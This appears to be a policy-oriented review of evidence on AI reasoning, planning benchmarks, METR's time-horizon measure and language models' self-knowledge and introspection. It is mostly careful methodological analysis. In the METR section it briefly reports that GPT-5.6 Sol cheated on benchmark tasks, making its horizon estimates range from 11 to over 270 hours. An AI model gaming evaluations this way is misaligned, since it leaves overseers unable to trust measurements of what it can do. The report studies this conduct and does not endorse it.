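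When Apple's researchers switched off the random element in DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, the model collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This is good evidence that random sampling is not the main cause of the collapse. It is not evidence against Raju and Netrapalli's account of slips, in which the errors arise inside the model with or without random sampling.

The best evidence for slips comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The researchers split a 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and had models vote on each move until one answer was far enough ahead. The system made no errors. Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one, so the models must usually have been able to make each move. But the researchers designed the splitting and voting, and no model in Apple's test did either on its own.

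So the Tower of Hanoi collapse probably came more from accumulated errors than from lacking the method. The small river crossings are better evidence of weak reasoning, since they are short and require search. Whether careful execution is part of reasoning depends on the definition. Under either definition, an office that needs a thousand exact steps done without tools or checking should not have relied on these models.

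### Altered problems and the survey of failures

Some of the same Apple researchers had raised a related doubt in 2024. Their GSM-Symbolic test changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, which should make no difference to anyone who understands the method. Models' scores fell, and adding an irrelevant sentence lowered them further. The researchers suspected the models were matching patterns from their training data. The test was a good idea, but its scores are for models from 2024. Anyone who cites them about a current model should first have that model tested on the altered problems.

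More recent studies often generate new problems, which is a stricter way to rule out memorised answers. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models reconstruct random logical formulas from data, one term at a time, with each new term depending on the earlier ones. As the number of earlier terms grew, accuracy on the next term collapsed, even in leading models, unless the models could write and run code. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved considerably harder versions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but they too failed once the puzzles became hard enough. Developers have since released stronger models than any in that comparison.

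*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes the broadest case that weaknesses persist. The survey distinguishes outright failure from unstable success, where a model passes a test but fails a slightly reworded version. For example, GPT-4o and o1-mini can pass many standard tests of inferring what another person believes, but they still make mistakes when the story changes slightly. The order of information in a prompt also affects models' answers, and old information interferes with newer updates much more in models than in people.

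A survey of failures can't show how common they are, because it collects only failures. Many of the studies in it tested models that are now several generations old. It is much more useful as a list of things to test for than as a description of any model on sale today.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Other results, however, far exceed anything earlier models achieved. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem,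 a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found a counterexample, and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

These results show that a language model can solve problems that nobody had solved before. If people still call the process pattern matching, the term has to include discovering new mathematics, so it no longer implies much about what models can't do. An expert panel's statement that AI lacks novel mathematical insight is out of date. Koplow and colleagues, whose own test shows a collapse, accept that solutions to open problems suggest some ability to reason beyond the training data.

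A model that can find new proofs may not do so reliably. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model behind the October manuscripts had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It produced solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That rate is extraordinary for open problems in mathematics, and a low rate matters less when users can tell which answers are right, as mathematicians often can. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Even so, the model evidently still makes simple mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*.

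Readers also cannot tell from a finished proof whether the model reached it by one sustained line of thought or by a long search. Running Apple's puzzles and the reworded problems on the models that produced the proofs would help, but outsiders cannot do that while the companies keep those models private.

### Checks an adviser can make

When a study reports that a model can't reason, an adviser who has the test items and transcripts can check a lot without special equipment.

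Policymakers can first check whether the test items have solutions. For puzzles, the researchers should be able to supply a worked solution to the largest one, or show that an ordinary search program finds one. For written questions, someone who knows the subject can answer a sample without seeing the answer key. An error in the key can make a capable model appear to fail, as can a river-crossing puzzle whose boat is too small for the crossing to be possible.

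Policymakers can estimate how much output a puzzle requires by multiplying the number of steps in the shortest answer by the tokens per step, then adding room for reasoning. Khan and colleagues estimate that reasoning takes 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for moderately complex puzzles. With that allowance, Lawsen's figures imply that a 12-disk puzzle would just fit within 64,000 tokens and a 13-disk puzzle would not. Policymakers can also check whether the model had to answer in one go, since this can affect the result. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning solved 0.3% of logic puzzles when asked directly and 30% when it could make moves, check them and correct itself.

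A model's failure on a test is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline, but Apple gave none for its puzzles. Few people would expect to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. If most educated adults failed under the same conditions, a model's failure would be poor evidence that it lacks something people have. If most of them solved the three-pair river crossing, a model's failure on that puzzle would be stronger evidence. The comparison is fair only if people get the same instructions, time limits and tools as the model.

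Altered test items help to detect memorised answers. An adviser can ask for the same problems with new names and numbers, in a different order, or with an irrelevant sentence added. A sharp drop in the score suggests the original was too high. But the altered problems must be as hard as the originals, which is easy to get wrong. In the river-crossing problem, for example, giving six pairs a boat that holds four makes it solvable, but also turns it into a much easier kind of puzzle.

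Finally, policymakers can read some of the failed transcripts, starting at the first mistake. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints one in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, plays a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly for 22 moves and then puts a disk on top of a smaller one. It continues with invalid moves and reports at move 63 that it has finished, although the puzzle needs 127. This is a real failure that no change to the token limit would have prevented. *LEAD* (2026) makes such reading easier by having the model write down the position after every move, so a reader can tell whether it chose a bad move or lost track of the disks. Other transcripts will show a correct answer in an unexpected format, a refusal to write out a long list, or nothing because the software failed. The 480 straight failures at Checker Jumping are worth inspecting this way, since a fault in reading the answers could also produce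 a zero on every attempt.

An adviser should ask for a rerun if nobody kept the transcripts of a test. Earlier versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4, set to reason only briefly, got 7 of 11 rule-based problems right, and took this as a sign that its reasoning depended on how much computing it could use. The researchers later found that none of their saved programs reproduced the figure. They reran the same 11 problems, this time logging every response, and the model got them all right. They withdrew the claim and said that a fault in their test software had probably caused the original score.

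## Planning and the problem of outdated results

A test with no faulty puzzles can still mislead if newer models have overtaken the ones it covered. This happened in the dispute over whether language models can plan. In 2023 there was solid evidence that they mostly could not. By 2026 a language model had solved more problems than the best specialised planning programs on a fresh test, yet researchers were still citing the old results in the present tense.

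### What planning researchers test

A planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a list of permitted actions, each with conditions that must hold before anyone can take it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. A program checks the plan one action at a time, so the check doesn't depend on human judgment. The Tower of Hanoi is a planning problem.

The best-known test is Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple's researchers also used. A hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The hand can hold only one block at a time and cannot move a block that has another on top.

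The table shows a small problem in ordinary words and in a disguised version that replaces words with codes. The codes "pred7" for "on" and "act3" for "stack" come from *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026). The other codes are illustrative.

| | Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A; A and B are on the table | pred7 C A; pred2 A; pred2 B |
| Goal | A is on B; B is on C | pred7 A B; pred7 B C |
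| Part of one rule | To stack X on Y, the hand must hold X and Y must be clear. Then X is on Y. | act3 X Y needs pred4 X and pred5 Y. Then pred7 X Y. |
| A correct plan | Unstack C from A; put down C; pick up B; stack B on C; pick up A; stack A on B | act4 C A; act2 C; act1 B; act3 B C; act1 A; act3 A B |

Even this problem requires some looking ahead. Someone who clears A and immediately puts it on B meets half the goal but must then undo the move, because B has to go onto C first.

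The two versions are the same problem, so a classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible actions, does equally well on both. A language model might not, because its training data contain a lot of text about stacking blocks and it could produce a correct plan by recalling similar ones. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a set of tests for this reason. Most earlier claims about planning rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to distinguish planning from retrieving common knowledge.

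### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The first results were poor. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced correct plans for an average of about 12% of problems across several kinds. It solved about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld problems but at most about 4% of the disguised ones. That gap was the most important result, because a system that had worked out plans from the rules should have done almost as well when the names changed.

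Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan or check their plans by themselves. They proposed using the models to suggest plans for other programs to check.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within days and reported the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of the longer problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem, usually in under a second.

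PlanBench's ordinary problems were by then too easy to show much about the best models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks, and some of these problems need plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, following the settings of an international planning competition, and did not let the models use tools. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

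| System | Ordinary problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner, competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

This is strong evidence that the best language models can now plan, but weaker evidence that they outperform the planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads only because of two domains with repetitive action patterns, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. On the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini solved 156. The planners also typically finish within seconds, while the models need large clusters of chips.

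Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone, so some of its success may come from familiarity. But disguising the problems reduced the number it solved by seven in total across those four domains, and by seven across the four it never recognised. If its success depended mainly on recognising the domains, the second drop should have been much larger.

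GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that solved nearly eight times as many of the ordinary problems. A researcher who tested only GPT-4.1 on its release day would therefore have underestimated what AI could do, even though the result was new.

### Planning a puzzle and finishing a long task

"Planning" can also mean carrying out a long task in a changing environment. Bengio and colleagues use the word this way when they write that AI systems struggle with long-term planning, giving the example of a website's pop-up advertisement derailing an entire task. An agent booking travel has none of the advantages of Blocksworld, where the model is given the whole situation at the start, every action works and nothing unexpected happens.

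A model's success at solving planning problems is weak evidence that it can carry out projects, and vice versa. GPT-5 found a correct 1,729-step plan for a lift carrying passengers between floors. In the same year, it succeeded on only about half of the software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. The pop-up failure therefore does little to refute Corrêa and colleagues, and the lift plan does little to show that agents can run projects.

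### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of AI performance on long tasks is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long people took. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

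The curve has roughly the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizons were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which gives a *b* of about 0.81, so its predicted success rate on an eight-hour task was about 26%. At 99% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of about half a minute, but METR does not publish that level because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

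The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, who is slower than someone familiar with the project. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean it has an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is far more useful than the average suggests to a user who can tell the tasks it always completes from those it always fails.

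Individual time horizon estimates are uncertain, but the trend is less so. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

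The doublings may not all be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress through the easier range would look faster on METR's chart than it was.

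METR's older tasks also became too easy. Only five of the 228 took people 16 hours or longer. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the main problem was cheating, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

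In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports the latest figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. According to these figures, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months. The headline omits the success rate, which is a serious omission if the rate is 50%.

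The same update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who rated none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon on software tasks does not imply a one-week horizon on all office work, as METR itself warns.

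### One measure cited for opposite conclusions

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, has called METR's measure the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Others use the measure as evidence against such forecasts. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's results on an online forum, including a record 50% horizon. One reader replied that the 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the project's scenario, whose curve reached four hours by the end of 2025.

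Both sides quoted METR correctly, but one relied on the rate of growth and the other on the level at a stricter success rate. In a single report, Bengio and colleagues cite a doubling time of about seven months as a sign of rapid progress and the 25-minute figure as a sign that reliable automation of long tasks was infeasible. These statements are compatible because a level can rise quickly and still be low.

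Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues for caution using data from companies' own work. An extrapolation of METR's chart gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast the automation of real jobs, but a weaker one to METR's measurements, because the 26.7 hours comes from an index that merges benchmarks, not from METR's tests.

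OpenAI's figures also look less bleak at a lower required success rate, since its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks. On real work, success seems to fall only gradually as tasks get longer, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% greatly shortens the time horizon. Anyone who cites a time horizon should give the success rate and the kind of task, and say whether the argument depends on the horizon's length or on how it is changing over time.

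### How a finding ages before it reaches policymakers

A result has at least three dates: when researchers ran the test, when they published the result, and when somebody cited it. Readers usually see only the last two. The history of GPT-5's time horizon shows how much can change between these dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Probably July 2025 | METR tests GPT-5; a measurement takes at least one to two weeks |
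| 6 August 2025 | METR adds GPT-5 to its chart, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 19 December 2025 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues report that the most capable systems reach 50% on tasks of "just over two hours" and 80% on 25-minute tasks |
| 20 February 2026 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours after a correction in March |
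| 8 May 2026 | METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |
| 20 November 2026 | METR publishes its update with longer tasks; the best models reach about a working week |

The figures in the February report match METR's results for GPT-5, so they were about six months old on publication, and METR had already published a horizon roughly twice as long. Any panel has to stop collecting evidence at some point, so the gap does not make the report careless. It also does not refute the conclusion about reliability, which rested on the 80% level. But an official who quotes "just over two hours" as the current limit in December 2026 is relying on a test from about 16 months earlier and is wrong by a factor of nearly 20.

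Forecasters who follow the field closely have also fallen behind. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Researchers can add to the delay by citing an old finding as though it were current. In July 2026, *Search, Fail, Recover* said that standard language models reliably fail on Blocksworld problems "beyond a few blocks", citing studies from 2023 and 2024. That may still be true of small models without reasoning, but a policymaker could easily assume it applies to AI in general. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, published three months earlier, treats the earlier finding as outdated and examines whether models' plans are as short as possible.

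A paper's date can also make its results look older than they are. Corrêa and colleagues first circulated their work in November 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. The updated version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, so a citation to "Corrêa and colleagues, 2025" may refer to either set of results. Checking which models were tested is a safer way to tell how recent the results are than relying on the paper's year.

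### Claims about a model and claims about a method

"GPT-4 solved about a third of small Blocksworld problems" is a claim about one model, so results from later models can't make it false. Only an error in the original test, or a rerun of GPT-4 with a different result, could do that. The claim does stop being useful for judging newer products. A single clean success by a new model refutes the broader claim that "the best models can't plan", because the best models change with every release.

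Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that models which write one token after another cannot plan by themselves. This claim covers every model of that kind, including future ones, so it is far more valuable if true, and far easier to refute, than a claim about current models. It would be refuted by one such model that solves new, disguised problems without outside help.

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to have done so. The claim can still be defended by limiting it to models without reasoning, on the grounds that reasoning models are a different kind of system. That distinction is legitimate, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati put o1 in a separate category in 2024, well before these results. But the narrower claim is of little help to an official assessing the reasoning models now on sale. The refutation is strong but not conclusive, because outsiders can't inspect everything that happens behind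 a company's interface.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) also challenges the claim that models cannot check their own plans. It describes a way to improve models' plans by having the models criticise them. A fair test of the claim would compare a model's verdicts with those of a plan-checking program on plans for new problems, including some that look convincing but are incorrect.

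Despite these scores, the critics are also right that a language model offers no guarantee that its plan is valid, or that it will find a plan whenever one exists. Even 360 correct answers out of 360 would not be enough, because a guarantee requires a proof about the system. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed pairing the model with a program that checks its plans, and this remedy has held up well. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a model proposes plans and a checking program returns the errors for repair. This combination solved 99.7–100% of ordinary Blocksworld problems. An official buying a system to schedule trains should ask for a checker, however well the model scores alone.

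### When to rerun an old test

Before anyone uses an old negative finding as evidence about current models, the test needs to be rerun if a developer has since released a model that does clearly better on related tasks, or if users have gained something the test left out, such as reasoning or the ability to run programs. Time horizons are doubling about every four months, so most negative findings more than half a year old will meet at least one of these conditions.

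An old finding does not need retesting when it is cited only as history, when it rests on a mathematical proof, or when someone has already run a comparable test on current models. Corrêa and colleagues have run such a test for Blocksworld, so there is no reason to cite GPT-4's scores on it as a present limit. Old successes are usually safer to cite than old failures, because newer models tend to keep the abilities of earlier ones.

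A rerun can be small. Suppose the old model solved 4% of the disguised problems. A new model with the same ability would have less than a 1% chance of solving four or more out of 20, so four successes are enough to treat the old figure as outdated. The problems should be new, to avoid contamination. It also helps to retest the original model if it is still available. If it now passes too, a change in the set-up probably explains some of the improvement.

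If the new model also fails, the finding gets a new date and stays current until the next major release. Some studies are too expensive to repeat, or go wrong when researchers try, as METR found with its trial of experienced developers. Officials can still cite these old results in the past tense, with the model's name and the test date, but they should not base a decision about current models on them alone.

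## Self-knowledge and the problem of differing definitions

Whether language models know themselves is hard to settle, in large part because researchers use "self-knowledge" for several abilities. Rerunning a test on newer models can't resolve that kind of dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, calls the results on models' access to their own inner states "mixed", but many of those results concern different questions. "Models know themselves" can mean that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, that it predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, that it detects its own internal states, or that its written reasoning gives the real reasons for its answers. Recognising a test as a test is a further ability. A model can have any of these abilities without the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

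### Finding out what a score measures

Construct validity (whether a test measures what it should) is harder to establish for self-knowledge than for planning, because a program can check a plan but not a report about an inner state. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of construct validity to psychology, where researchers needed tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Scores should agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not simply follow scores for different abilities (discriminant validity).

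An adviser can check a single study by naming the ability exactly, listing the other ways a model could get the same score, and looking for a control that separates them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* for a test in which models sorted sentences into two groups. The groups depended on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, so success seemed to require access to those numbers. But the sentences described either wrongdoing or harmless acts, so a model could have sorted them by meaning instead. When Singh and colleagues redefined the groups so that they still depended on the activations but no longer matched the meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common group. The original scores were therefore no evidence that the models had access to their activations, though this doesn't prove that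 they lack it.

The same steps apply to all four claims.

| Claim | Rival explanation of a good result | Control that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence matches accuracy | The model recognises questions that anyone would find hard | Another model estimates the first model's chance of success |
| A model predicts its own behaviour best | The behaviour is easy to infer from examples | A second, very similar model learns from the same examples |
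| A model detects its internal states | Tampering makes the answer "yes" likelier, or anything odd does | Unrelated yes-or-no questions, and oddities in the prompt |
| Written reasoning gives the real reasons | The reasons merely sound plausible | Researchers change the supposed cause and run the model again |

The control for confidence matters only to someone who wants to know where the confidence comes from. A hospital can use well-calibrated confidence regardless of its source.

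### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The table shows three hypothetical models that each answer 100 questions.

| Model | Stated confidence | Number of answers | Accuracy | Brier score, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 100 | 80% | 0.20 |
| B | 80% | 100 | 80% | 0.16 |
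| C | 95% | 60 | 95% | 0.11 |
| C | 30% | 40 | 30% | |

Model A is overconfident. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every answer, so a doctor couldn't use it to decide which answers to check. Model C gets only 69 questions right, yet its confidence is by far the most useful. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

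ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score on 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy even did worse than a baseline of random guessing with suitably low confidence. That sounds impossible, but Model A shows how it can happen. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.19, slightly better than A. Nobody should prefer the guesser as an adviser, so a buyer needs to see accuracy as well as the Brier score.

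Older results look more favourable. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models estimate whether they would answer a question correctly. According to *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), Kadavath's team also tested whether models predicted their own knowledge better than other models did, with mixed but generally positive results. Those models were at about GPT-3's level, so the findings are dated.

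They also did not concern the percentages a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked for a percentage state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The models it covers have a well-calibrated internal signal of their own accuracy, but their stated confidence follows a separate, almost unrelated signal. Stated confidence became considerably more accurate when it was adjusted to match the internal signal. The claims that models know what they know and that their stated confidence is uninformative can therefore both be true of the same model.

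A model's stated confidence can also rank answers usefully even when the percentages are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. It had given the success a higher probability than the failure in about 71% of all possible pairs of one success and one failure, compared with 50% expected by chance. A mathematician with limited time could use such a ranking to decide which problems to try first, though the study tested only one model in one field.

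### Why self-prediction needs an outside observer

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct self-report is not enough for introspection. The report must also be more reliable than what an outsider could infer with the same amount of computation or less, an advantage researchers call privileged access. In their example, a researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Without an outside observer for comparison, a test can't distinguish privileged access from ordinary inference.

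In their own experiment, models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks words, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. They were also no more accurate at judging the setting from their own sentences than from other models' sentences.

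Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with an outside observer's. They trained Llama 70B, a model from Meta, on up to 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be. They trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain their lower accuracy.

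Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models and reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. For each pair, they compared a model's internal preference, measured by the probability it assigns to each sentence, with its answer when asked directly which is better. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near twin, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point, but they did not. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

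The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Before the extra training, the models in *Looking Inward* did about as badly as always guessing the most common response. Both papers therefore find little self-knowledge in models not trained for it, and the disagreement is about what the training brought out.

Song, Mahowald and Hu raise the strong objection that any model resembles itself more than it resembles another company's model, which alone could give Llama an advantage over GPT-4o. The best reply is a further experiment by Binder and colleagues, who changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%), without being trained on questions about the change. A fixed set of learned facts about itself would not explain this result. Repeating the original test with a nearly identical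 model as the observer would be more decisive.

A model can predict its own behaviour well through ordinary inference. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would give in to hints or to the question "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5% of the time. But GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy, so Llama's score does not by itself show self-knowledge.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict both itself and the other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. This null result is fairly strong for models of that size, because any effect of similarity between the predictor and its target should have favoured self-prediction. But Binder and colleagues also found almost no advantage in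 GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested, and none for properties of long answers such as film reviews. The evidence so far supports the narrow claim that, with training, some larger models can predict simple features of their own short answers better than another model can.

### Detecting an injected "thought"

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in October 2025) tests whether Anthropic's models notice when a researcher changes their internal activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

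At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is no, which rules out a general bias toward "yes" as the explanation. But the prompt had told the model that injections were possible. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

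A "yes" from such a model is informative, but a "no" provides very little information. If half of all trials contain an injection, and the model detects 20% of the injections and raises no false alarms, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported up to 54% of injections, depending on where in the network they were made, but never named more than 14% correctly. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", which suggests that it could detect a change without identifying the concept. Naming the concept is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than reporting the injection, because adding the pattern for "dust" makes a model more likely to write "dust" anyway.

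Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that just counting "yes" answers would exaggerate the ability. At many points in the network, Qwen was just as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection. At one of the better settings, it answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. Its "yes" rate there was higher when asked about an injection to itself than for any control question, so they conclude that some of the detection is genuine.

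Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect injections specifically. In some trials, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Both may have been reacting to anything unusual.

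Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a harder test partly in response. They kept the text identical, injected a concept at one of ten positions, and had the model name the position or answer "none". Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, against 10% for guessing. The models did not have the same success when the concept words were put into the text instead. A general tendency to say "yes" does not easily explain these results. However, the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and some set-ups produced many false alarms. With shuffled digits as labels, the Llama model named a position on 87% of the trials without an injection.

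*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the best evidence that models' reports of injections reflect more than a bias towards "yes". After only its first round of training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After the later training that makes it an assistant, it gave no false alarms and still detected some injections. Detecting a change and naming the concept also relied on largely different parts of the network. When the researchers removed the part of the model's activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose to 7.3%. Poor elicitation may therefore hide some of the ability, as it does in tests of other skills. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports this, since the open models it covers deny injections in their written answers, while the probabilities behind their words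 show a signal.

A model can detect a state on some trials without having a general ability to introspect. Singh and colleagues point out that a one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on a real internal change, but few people would call it introspection. Most people would want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, through a process separate from the one that does the task.

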